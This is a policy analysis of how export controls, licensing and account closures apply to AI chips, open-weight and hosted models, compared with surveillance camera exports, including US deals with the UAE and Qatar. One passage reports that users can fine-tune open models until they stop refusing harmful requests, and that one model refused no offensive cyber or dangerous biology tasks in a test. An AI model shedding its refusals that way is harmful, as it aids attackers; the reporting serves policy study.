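
Zambia's political opening now looks much less secure. After the August 2026 election, the authorities closed and cordoned off courts across the country for what they called security assessments (Times of Zambia, 2026, *Govt shuts down key public offices over security concerns*). The president's office denied that he had ordered the closures. In November, petitioners asked to remove the presidential term limit, and Mwiimbu, by then justice minister, said the government would not interfere (Chanda, 2026, *Govt won't interfere*).

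On 1 December, Human Rights Watch's *Zambia* (2026) reported that the authorities had shut down a planned civil society protest, and warned of growing intolerance towards opponents of an apparent campaign to extend Hichilema's time in office. There is no evidence that police used the cameras against these opponents, but they could do so with the network that Mwiimbu kept in 2022.

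## Which of these controls can reach AI chips, model weights and hosted models

Zambia's new government could keep its predecessor's cameras because they were already installed. Some forms of advanced AI are just as hard to take back, while others stay under the supplier's control while people use them. AI chips are the specialised processors that developers need to train and run large models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine its output) and run the model without the developer's continuing consent. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can monitor its use and withdraw access.

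### Five questions about each technology

| | Camera systems | AI chips | Open-weight models | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many suppliers are there? | Many, in 36 exporting countries | Very few for the most advanced chips | Many | About four major providers of closed models |
| Do all of them accept the rules? | No, China's do not | Most of the key manufacturers do, but Chinese chipmakers do not | No | Each sets its own |
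| Can anyone see a transfer? | Usually | The first sale, but often not a resale | No | Nothing changes hands, and the provider has a record of each account |
| Can the supplier observe use? | Only with access to the police's records | Rarely, though a data centre knows its customers | No | Yes, in part |
| Can the supplier withdraw access? | Slowly, by ending maintenance | Hardly | No | Yes, within minutes |

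Export licences for cameras are weak mainly because there are so many sellers and the largest group, in China, does not follow Western rules. Beraja and colleagues argue that governments should regulate trade in AI as they regulate products whose harm crosses borders, but for cameras that would require an agreement with China. Camera networks are easier to control in other ways. They are hard to hide because workers have to install them in the street, and they gradually fail without spare parts.

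### Why chips are easier to license than cameras

Very few companies handle an advanced AI chip before its first sale. A company such as Nvidia designs it, a factory (usually one belonging to Taiwan's TSMC) makes the circuits, and a specialist firm packages and tests it. The factory depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States and a few allies can therefore restrict most of the world's supply by regulating a small number of companies. Street cameras can use older chips from many factories, so regulating a similarly small group of companies could not restrict their production in the same way.

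Scarcity also makes it harder for a refused buyer to find chips elsewhere. Suppose officials stop a company from buying 100,000 advanced chips, and it gets 20,000 from smugglers and the equivalent of another 20,000 from Chinese factories. It ends up with 40% of what it wanted. By contrast, a police force that cannot buy 2,000 cameras from one vendor can usually get all of them from another.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the computing power in AI chips shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Export controls explain only part of this gap, because American companies have also spent far more on data centres.

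### The AI Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. Miller & Chevalier explain that the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies would not have needed licences. Most other countries would have needed them, but officials would normally have approved the sale. Officials would normally have refused licences for China and other third-tier countries.

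The rule would also have required licences to export model weights, but only for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It was aimed at transfers of secret weights to foreign data centres. A developer could still have published a model's weights for everyone to download.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, after protests from industry and American allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS formally repealed the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The repeal also removed the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States therefore has licensing rules written for advanced chips but none written for AI models.

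Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies headquartered there. Since January 2026, officials have considered applications for some of these chips case by case instead of normally refusing them. The November rule extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the US can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sale.

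Unlike camera controls, chip controls also require checks at the factory. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published the day after the Diffusion Rule and still in force, requires chipmakers and packagers to check who designed a chip and who will get it. They must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country that needs a licence.

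The November rule's largest change concerns rented computing power. Previously, a Chinese company that could not buy chips could use them over the internet in, say, a Malaysian data centre. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide such companies with more than a set amount of computing power. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Owners and operators already serving such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

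BIS measures the power of a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold for a data centre is 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by spreading the work over several buildings.

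These controls are not designed to stop a government from spying on its own citizens. The dangers BIS lists in the November rule include weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but not domestic repression. Uganda is neither under a US arms embargo nor one of the five added countries. A Ugandan police force that wanted a few dozen chips to search video could probably get them without anyone reviewing its human rights record.

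### What is known about smuggling

Chips are easiest to control before the first sale and much harder to follow afterwards. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a US Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer", several resales away from Nvidia (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

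Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts how it became a major buyer of AI chips. In November 2023, a newly formed Singaporean company took over Megaspeed, three weeks after the United States had barred AI chip sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. Four days after the takeover, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, although it had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. The Chinese company Alibaba then became its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. The sellers did not need a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

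When Nvidia tried to inspect its shipments, Megaspeed blocked some of the checks. Huang said Nvidia began to suspect that Megaspeed wanted to hide some boxes, according to the Korea Times. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal no-sale list in June 2025, but the company kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire suspects that one of them was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. US rules do not forbid sales of AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States.

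Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips into China, and the Justice Department is still investigating. Nobody has published a reliable count of diverted chips. The case does show that a dominant supplier could not stop a customer it had blacklisted from getting its products, a problem shared by police camera vendors that sell through distributors.

Enforcement has had more success against companies that make chipmaking tools. Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay $140 million after selling to a customer that was a front for a Chinese military university. Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlicensed exports from South Korea. Miller & Chevalier reports that BIS has asked for $215 million more for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement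 team.

McGuire expects Congress to tighten the rules further by the end of 2026 by passing several measures, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would ban the sale of a class of ASML's chipmaking machines to China. The ban on machines could matter more in the long run, because a machine can produce chips for years, while a smuggled chip adds only one to China's supply.

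### How far behind open-weight models are

Chip controls can slow the training of new models, but they cannot retrieve a model that a developer has already released. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore the best available measure of what restrictions on closed models can achieve.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, using an index of scores on several tests. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's developer published its weights. The best open-weight model in December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

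Kimi's lag grew by 29 days in 29 days because the calculation uses today's date, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears. Lags for earlier releases ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private. If so, the full gap is longer than three months.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity, where misuse can do the most immediate damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers found that the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Lee and Barry, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). In May, Epoch had estimated a four-month gap in general ability (*Open-weight models*).

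The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older open models and got a lower figure. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two estimates overlap and come from different tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity when it came out, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

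Developers' own results can make the gap look smaller. GLM-5.3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch's combined index is a better guide, because a single test is weak evidence of how well a model performs a whole attack.

### What a delay can buy

A six-month delay gives defenders time to use the stronger closed models before attackers have equally good models that nobody can monitor. If defenders find and fix 15% of the remaining flaws in important software each month, 61% of the flaws are left after three months (0.85³) and 38% after six (0.85⁶). Doubling the delay from three months to six would leave attackers with about two-fifths fewer flaws to exploit.

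The benefit depends on users installing the fixes. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed in a controlled test that an open-weight model could exploit browser flaws whose fixes the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers for a short time. A delay also helps less where there is nothing to repair, since journalists, for example, cannot install an update that stops software from recognising their faces or sorting their messages.

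A developer can delay releasing a model's weights even if no law requires it. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026 while it finished safety work, and that it gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. Epoch described the model as open-weight by 16 October, so the pause lasted no more than about two months. The decision suggests that at least some Chinese developers consider the risk, but no rule requires every developer to wait.

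### Why nobody can recall a released model

A model's weights are a file. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A fast home connection of one gigabit per second could download them in about two and a half hours. The developer can then take down the original page, but it cannot delete copies on other people's computers. The model also needs no internet connection, technician, licence key or spare parts to run.

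Users can also train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests, and some open models refuse very little to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Holding a 1.1-terabyte model in memory still takes at least 14 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. That is beyond most individuals but easy for a police agency or a criminal group with money, and 14 H100s have less than 2% of the computing power at which the November rule applies to a data centre. Smaller models need less hardware, and Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer catch up with the best closed models within a year. Chip controls may therefore limit who can train a leading model or serve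 it to millions of people, but they do little to stop someone from quietly running one.

A ban on open release would have to cover developers in every country with the skill to train such models. It would also sacrifice major benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers diagnosing diseased cassava plants with a small model that runs on their phones without a signal. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

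### Closing accounts used for surveillance

Hosted models give the supplier far more control. The newsletter Interconnects AI counts about four substantial providers of closed models, compared with many providers of open ones, and each closed-model provider can read many of the requests it receives. Several have used this control against surveillance projects.

OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* in February 2025 that it had closed a group of accounts, probably in China. The users had used its models to write sales pitches and correct code for a tool that monitored social media. They claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services reports on protests in Western countries. The pitches and code don't show whether any security service received the reports.

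The New York Times reported that OpenAI's investigators believed the tool itself ran on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. If they were right, closing the accounts took away the users' programming assistant but left the surveillance tool working, and Meta had no equivalent way to switch it off.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported closing more accounts, including one whose user had suspected links to a Chinese government body. The user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would use travel and police records to track Uyghurs and other people considered "high-risk". OpenAI could see the plan early, which a camera maker almost never can. But a proposal is easy to write with another model or without one, so the closure probably did little to hinder the project.

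Providers can also cut off a state agency that is already running a system. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. The next month Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. According to The Guardian, the agency had moved the recordings within days of the first report and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

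Microsoft's action took effect much faster than a lack of maintenance, which makes a camera network fail gradually. But like most of the camera vendors that withdrew, Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed the project. A company that promises its customers privacy may know how much storage they use but very little about what is in it.

Even if a provider reads requests, most of its alerts are likely to be wrong, as most face recognition alerts are, because the targets are rare. Suppose 100 million people use a service and 1,000 of them are building surveillance tools. A filter that catches 900 of these and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else produces about 10,900 alerts, of which 8% are correct. Investigators have to check every alert, which is hard because a request to "summarise posts about a march" could come from a police unit, a newspaper or the march's organisers.

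Someone who loses an account can open another under a different name, move to a different provider or download an open-weight model. Stricter identity checks make new accounts harder to get, and a provider can reserve its most dangerous functions for organisations it has vetted. The American developer Anthropic does this with the cybersecurity abilities of its Mythos models. These measures work as long as the restricted model is clearly better than the free alternatives.

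### Where the comparison with cameras breaks down

Buyers of safe city systems are recognised governments. They sign contracts, borrow money and need engineers on site for months, which gives officials, lenders and journalists many chances to notice the deal. AI misuse also involves individuals and small groups, who need neither installation nor service. Delays and conditions at the point of sale can help with safe city systems, but they do not reach a person who downloads model weights at home.

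Hosted models also receive too many requests for governments to license each one, the way they can license the sale of 10,000 chips to a data centre. Researchers found 1,636 surveillance AI deals in 14 years, few enough for officials to examine each one, but a popular hosted model may receive that many requests in a second.

Camera surveillance harms people over years, so cutting off the police after the first abuse can still protect most of the people they would have tracked. A single cyberattack may be over before the provider closes the account, so refusing the request or restricting access beforehand matters more than being able to withdraw access later.

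The comparison works best for AI projects run by states. A government that wants to read millions of messages needs chips, a data centre, skilled staff and access to people's records, and it will probably sign contracts for some of them. Sania and colleagues trace the harm from surveillance systems to decisions by developers, administrators and users. A language model makes text and video easier to search, but the police still need the messages and the footage. Parliaments and courts in the buying country can therefore restrict access to the records, whichever model the police use. These limits can work even when the model is open-weight, but only where judges can enforce them against the government, and they don't reach criminal groups in other countries.

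### Delay or diversion

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, argues that restrictions on hosted models no longer serve a purpose. He agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that organisations should prepare for attackers to have these abilities, because free models have caught up so much. Preparation is clearly necessary, but Epoch and AISI both still measured a gap of several months between open and closed models, and each new closed model creates another gap. Restrictions on an ability become useless once an open model has it, but they can still give organisations time to prepare for a new one.

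Defenders now have to work harder to use the time before open-weight models catch up with frontier models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert, an advocate of open models, reconsidered the danger after a wave of serious software flaws became public in October 2026. Lambert took reports that emergency responders were under strain as a sign of "the system working", but expected the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. More disclosures don't by themselves prove that attacks have increased, because they can also mean that defenders are finding more flaws.

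The opposing argument is that restrictions send users to suppliers who impose none. Suppose a provider closes 100 accounts that belong to people building surveillance tools. Thirty give up, ten return under new names, and 60 switch to an open-weight model that is six months behind. The closures stopped 30 projects and made 60 somewhat worse, but the provider can now watch only ten of the 70 that continue. If it had left the accounts open, it might have learned who the customers were and warned the people under surveillance, but it would also have kept helping all 100 account holders.

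Which effect is larger depends on how good the substitutes are and how much the supplier could see before. A chipmaker sees little of how customers use its chips, so it loses little information when officials block a sale, and the buyer cannot easily find an equal product. The case for refusal is therefore strong, at least for now. A hosted provider may lose a lot of information, and its users have free alternatives. The provider therefore has more reason to start by refusing particular requests and to close the account once the purpose is clear.

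Over time, chip controls can also strengthen the suppliers they are meant to keep behind. Just as Hikvision moved towards Chinese components, Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips have a reason to buy Huawei's Ascend chips. Advanced chips are much harder to replace than camera parts, because a new factory needs machines that very few companies make. Restrictions on those machines could keep Chinese suppliers behind for some years, but they also give China more reason to develop its own machines. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 combines tighter controls on diversion with an effort to sell complete American AI systems to friendly countries, so that fewer of them turn to Chinese suppliers.

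## Government-backed AI exports and the conditions attached to them

The American effort to sell complete AI systems abroad began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It aims to spread American technology and standards, and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. As in the Chinese camera trade, the exporting government offers to help finance sales. A government that helps pay for a sale can also set terms for it, though the known loans for safe city systems did not limit how police could use the cameras.

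### What an American package contains

The order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025) requires each package to cover five layers: hardware (including chips, storage, cloud services and networks), systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for particular fields such as education or health care. The Commerce Department's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (International Trade Administration, 2026) adds defence and government administration to the example fields. Government administration could include police work.

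An American company without a foreign parent must lead the group of companies making the proposal. Foreign companies can join unless they come from, or are controlled by, a "country of concern" such as China. Officials presume that the hardware meets their content test if at least 51% of its value is American. The department can make exceptions, but this preference for home suppliers resembles the tied loans that financed many camera systems. An American company may build a package around a foreign open-weight model, but not a Chinese one.

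The order directs federal agencies to support the chosen packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, feasibility studies and political risk insurance. This support is not guaranteed, because each agency still applies its own lending standards. Chosen packages can also get faster export licence reviews and introductions to foreign governments.

Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). The Commerce Department announced the first 33 packages on 16 November (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Salesforce, for example, offers its cloud service, data management software, and AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. A second phase,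 for companies pursuing a single deal, opened on 30 November and does not require all five layers.

When it chooses packages, the department considers compliance with the programme's rules, the aims of the order, national security and cybersecurity. The national security review covers who will use a product and for what, but there is no separate human rights test. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Companies that don't need public support for a deal can turn it down if their customer dislikes the conditions.

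### Chinese offers, and what had been delivered

Chinese suppliers offer most of the same layers, often separately. Their leading open-weight models are free to download. Huawei opened cloud data centres in Riyadh in 2023 and Cairo in 2024, and KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reported that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were present in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). China's government has run AI workshops for officials from developing countries since 2024, in addition to the training camera vendors give police.

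Advanced chips are the weakest part of the Chinese offer. In May 2025 Malaysia announced plans for the first deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, but it would involve only 3,000 chips, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*.

Announcements on both sides can sound like completed projects:

| Project | What was agreed or announced | What that did not yet mean |
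|---|---|---|
| American export packages | 33 packages chosen in November 2026 | A sale, since applicants did not have to name a buyer |
| Qatar | The US agreed in November 2026 to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 | Orders for all 300,000 |
| UAE campus in Abu Dhabi | Data centres using five gigawatts of power, announced in May 2025 | A finished campus; the first 200 megawatts are 4% of the plan |
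| Huawei chips in Malaysia | Plans for 3,000 chips, announced in May 2025 | Delivery |

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) named the Emirati company G42 as leader of the group that would build the UAE project's infrastructure with American partners. The UAE's ambassador in Washington later said that the first advanced chips had arrived and the first 200 megawatts would start "shortly", according to Lokmat Times' *UAE-US AI partnership sets 'global benchmark' for secure tech cooperation*.

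### The conditions on chips for the UAE

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the clearest public terms for government-backed AI exports. This American export rule, which took effect on 10 July 2026, lets approved users in the UAE receive advanced AI chips without a licence.

| Subject | Known condition | Public and enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
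| Location | Licence-free chips must go to approved users in the UAE, but G42 and its affiliate Core42 may use any of their addresses there | Yes, under US export law |
| Users | UAE government agencies, eight American companies and their subsidiaries, and G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027 | Yes |
| Re-export | Sending chips on to China, or to an unapproved user inside the UAE, still requires a licence | Yes |
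| Inspection | An American export control officer works in the UAE, and G42 is testing a system to track chips | Partly; the rule sets no inspection schedule and does not mention the tracking |
| Domestic surveillance | The rule contains no limit | No |

The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. G42 and Core42 lose their approval in April 2027 unless they have become American companies or successfully apply to keep it. The expiry date gives Washington a chance to review how they have used the chips, but the rule includes no condition about their record on surveillance. Expiry would stop only new licence-free shipments, so G42 would keep the chips it already had.

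The rule also lets UAE government agencies buy some police equipment covered by American crime controls without an individual licence, and so without the human rights test that officials apply to licence applications. The lack of that test matters in the UAE, given the spyware attacks on the activist Ahmed Mansoor. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies easing the controls by citing the UAE's defence partnership with the United States and its support for American security interests. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return.

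The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes other promises made outside the rule. One is an assurance agreement, the IGAA, with binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and "responsible AI". Another is G42's tracking system, which is meant to give American partners a live view of the chips and record every task the chips run. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, praised G42's framework as a pilot when he spoke to a congressional committee.

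The tracking is meant to show whether only authorised organisations are using the chips. This would help catch a smuggler or a Chinese company renting computing power, but a ministry that searches activists' messages may be an authorised user. Counting chips wouldn't reveal the search either, because such a search could use a tiny share of a data centre's chips. About 140 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 0.14% of a 100,000-chip data centre, can run ten copies of a trillion-parameter model. To detect that kind of abuse, an inspector would need to know which agency ran the task, on whose records and for what purpose.

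### Leverage before and after the signature

An exporter has the most influence while the buyer is still waiting for money or equipment. Uganda's parliament had little room to demand changes because it voted on the camera loan after installation had begun. The United States made better use of its early leverage in 2024, when Microsoft wanted to sell advanced AI technology to the UAE. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* reports that the Biden administration required G42 to cut its ties with Chinese technology companies and engineers. That condition protected American technology from China, but officials could also have asked for limits on domestic surveillance then.

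Secrecy makes any condition harder to enforce, as the Mauritian auditor found with the camera leases. The American deals are more open in places. Anyone can read the UAE rule, including its list of users, although BIS issued it without asking for public comments. Qatar's agreement is known from a short summary in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), which mentions "rigorous" rules on access to the data centres and checks on customers but does not define a breach or name a penalty. The Cipher Brief reported that Senate Democrats had asked for more scrutiny of the 2025 Gulf deals, which they called a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls.

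After delivery, the exporter may also depend on the buyer. A bank that has lent a government money for cameras needs to be repaid, and American officials would have similar reasons for caution in the Gulf. The UAE has invested more than $1 trillion in the United States, according to BIS, and provides military support in the region. American companies will have expensive data centres there. Cutting off a Gulf government could put all this at risk, so a threat to do it over the arrest of a few activists may not be believable.

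An exporting country can respond to abuse more precisely when its own companies run the chips. Of the 300,000 chips for Qatar, 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate, and 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company. An American operator could suspend one abusive agency's account, as Microsoft did with an Israeli military unit, and keep serving hospitals. To stop abuse on QAI's chips, the US government would have to either persuade QAI to act or withhold later shipments.

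### What rights conditions could require

A lender or licensing agency could ask for much the same terms as a careful camera vendor, and would have more power to insist on them. The contract should be public, apart from details that would help an attacker, and should name the permitted and forbidden uses of the system. These terms should be specific enough for an auditor to test, such as a ban on searching private messages to identify journalists' sources, because a phrase like "responsible AI" is too vague.

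The auditor would need logs that the operator cannot delete, showing which agency ran each task, which databases it searched and which court order allowed it, where the law requires one. The judge in Buenos Aires needed similar records to expose the illegal face searches there. If G42's tracking system records tasks as the embassy describes, it could be a starting point. But an auditor whom the local government can dismiss may find nothing, so the lender should share the power to appoint the auditor, and people under surveillance should be able to complain to the auditor directly. Neither the American executive order nor the call for proposals provides for such complaints.

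Delivering chips in stages would let the exporter keep some leverage after the deal is signed. If QAI received its 100,000 chips in four equal shipments and an audit found abuse after the first, the exporter could withhold the remaining 75,000. After the third shipment it could withhold only 25,000, and after the fourth none. A government planning to misuse the chips might therefore behave well until the last shipment arrived. The exporter could keep some influence after that by making maintenance, loan payments or access to newer chips depend on later audits.

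Inspections also need staff, and BIS's chief has said that its enforcement is understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). A loan could include a fee for the auditor so that inspections do not depend on an agency's yearly budget.

### Whether strict terms lose the sale

Exporters object that a buyer who dislikes these terms will go to a Chinese supplier. The Trump administration has made a similar argument against broad chip controls, saying they could push allies and emerging markets towards China.

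Cheap finance can offset some of the burden of these conditions. A government buying a $100 million data centre might normally borrow at 8% and be willing to pay $20 million to avoid the audits and limits on use. If an American agency lends it the money at 5% for 20 years, with principal repayments starting in year six, the subsidy is worth about $23 million by the method used earlier for camera loans, slightly more than the conditions cost the buyer. But if a Chinese bank offers the same loan at 2% without conditions, its subsidy is worth $46 million. To match that offer, the American system would have to be good enough to be worth $43 million more to the buyer than the Chinese one.

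Rich Gulf states have less need for cheap loans, but they do need chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that only the United States can supply advanced chips at scale, and proposes making continued access depend on commitments from Gulf governments. G42's concessions in 2024 suggest that a buyer will accept burdensome terms to get these chips. Qatar's 300,000 chips are 100 times the number Malaysia planned to buy from Huawei, so China could not easily have matched that offer.

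The reply is weaker for a small surveillance project. A government could keep its American chips for approved work and search its citizens' messages with a free Chinese model on a few hundred Huawei chips. Conditions on American equipment alone would not cover that project. An agreement would have to cover the government's conduct on any equipment and make future American chip sales depend on it. BIS already makes a similar threat over smuggling. In its November 2026 chip rule, it warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export controls, but the rule contains no such threat over domestic surveillance.
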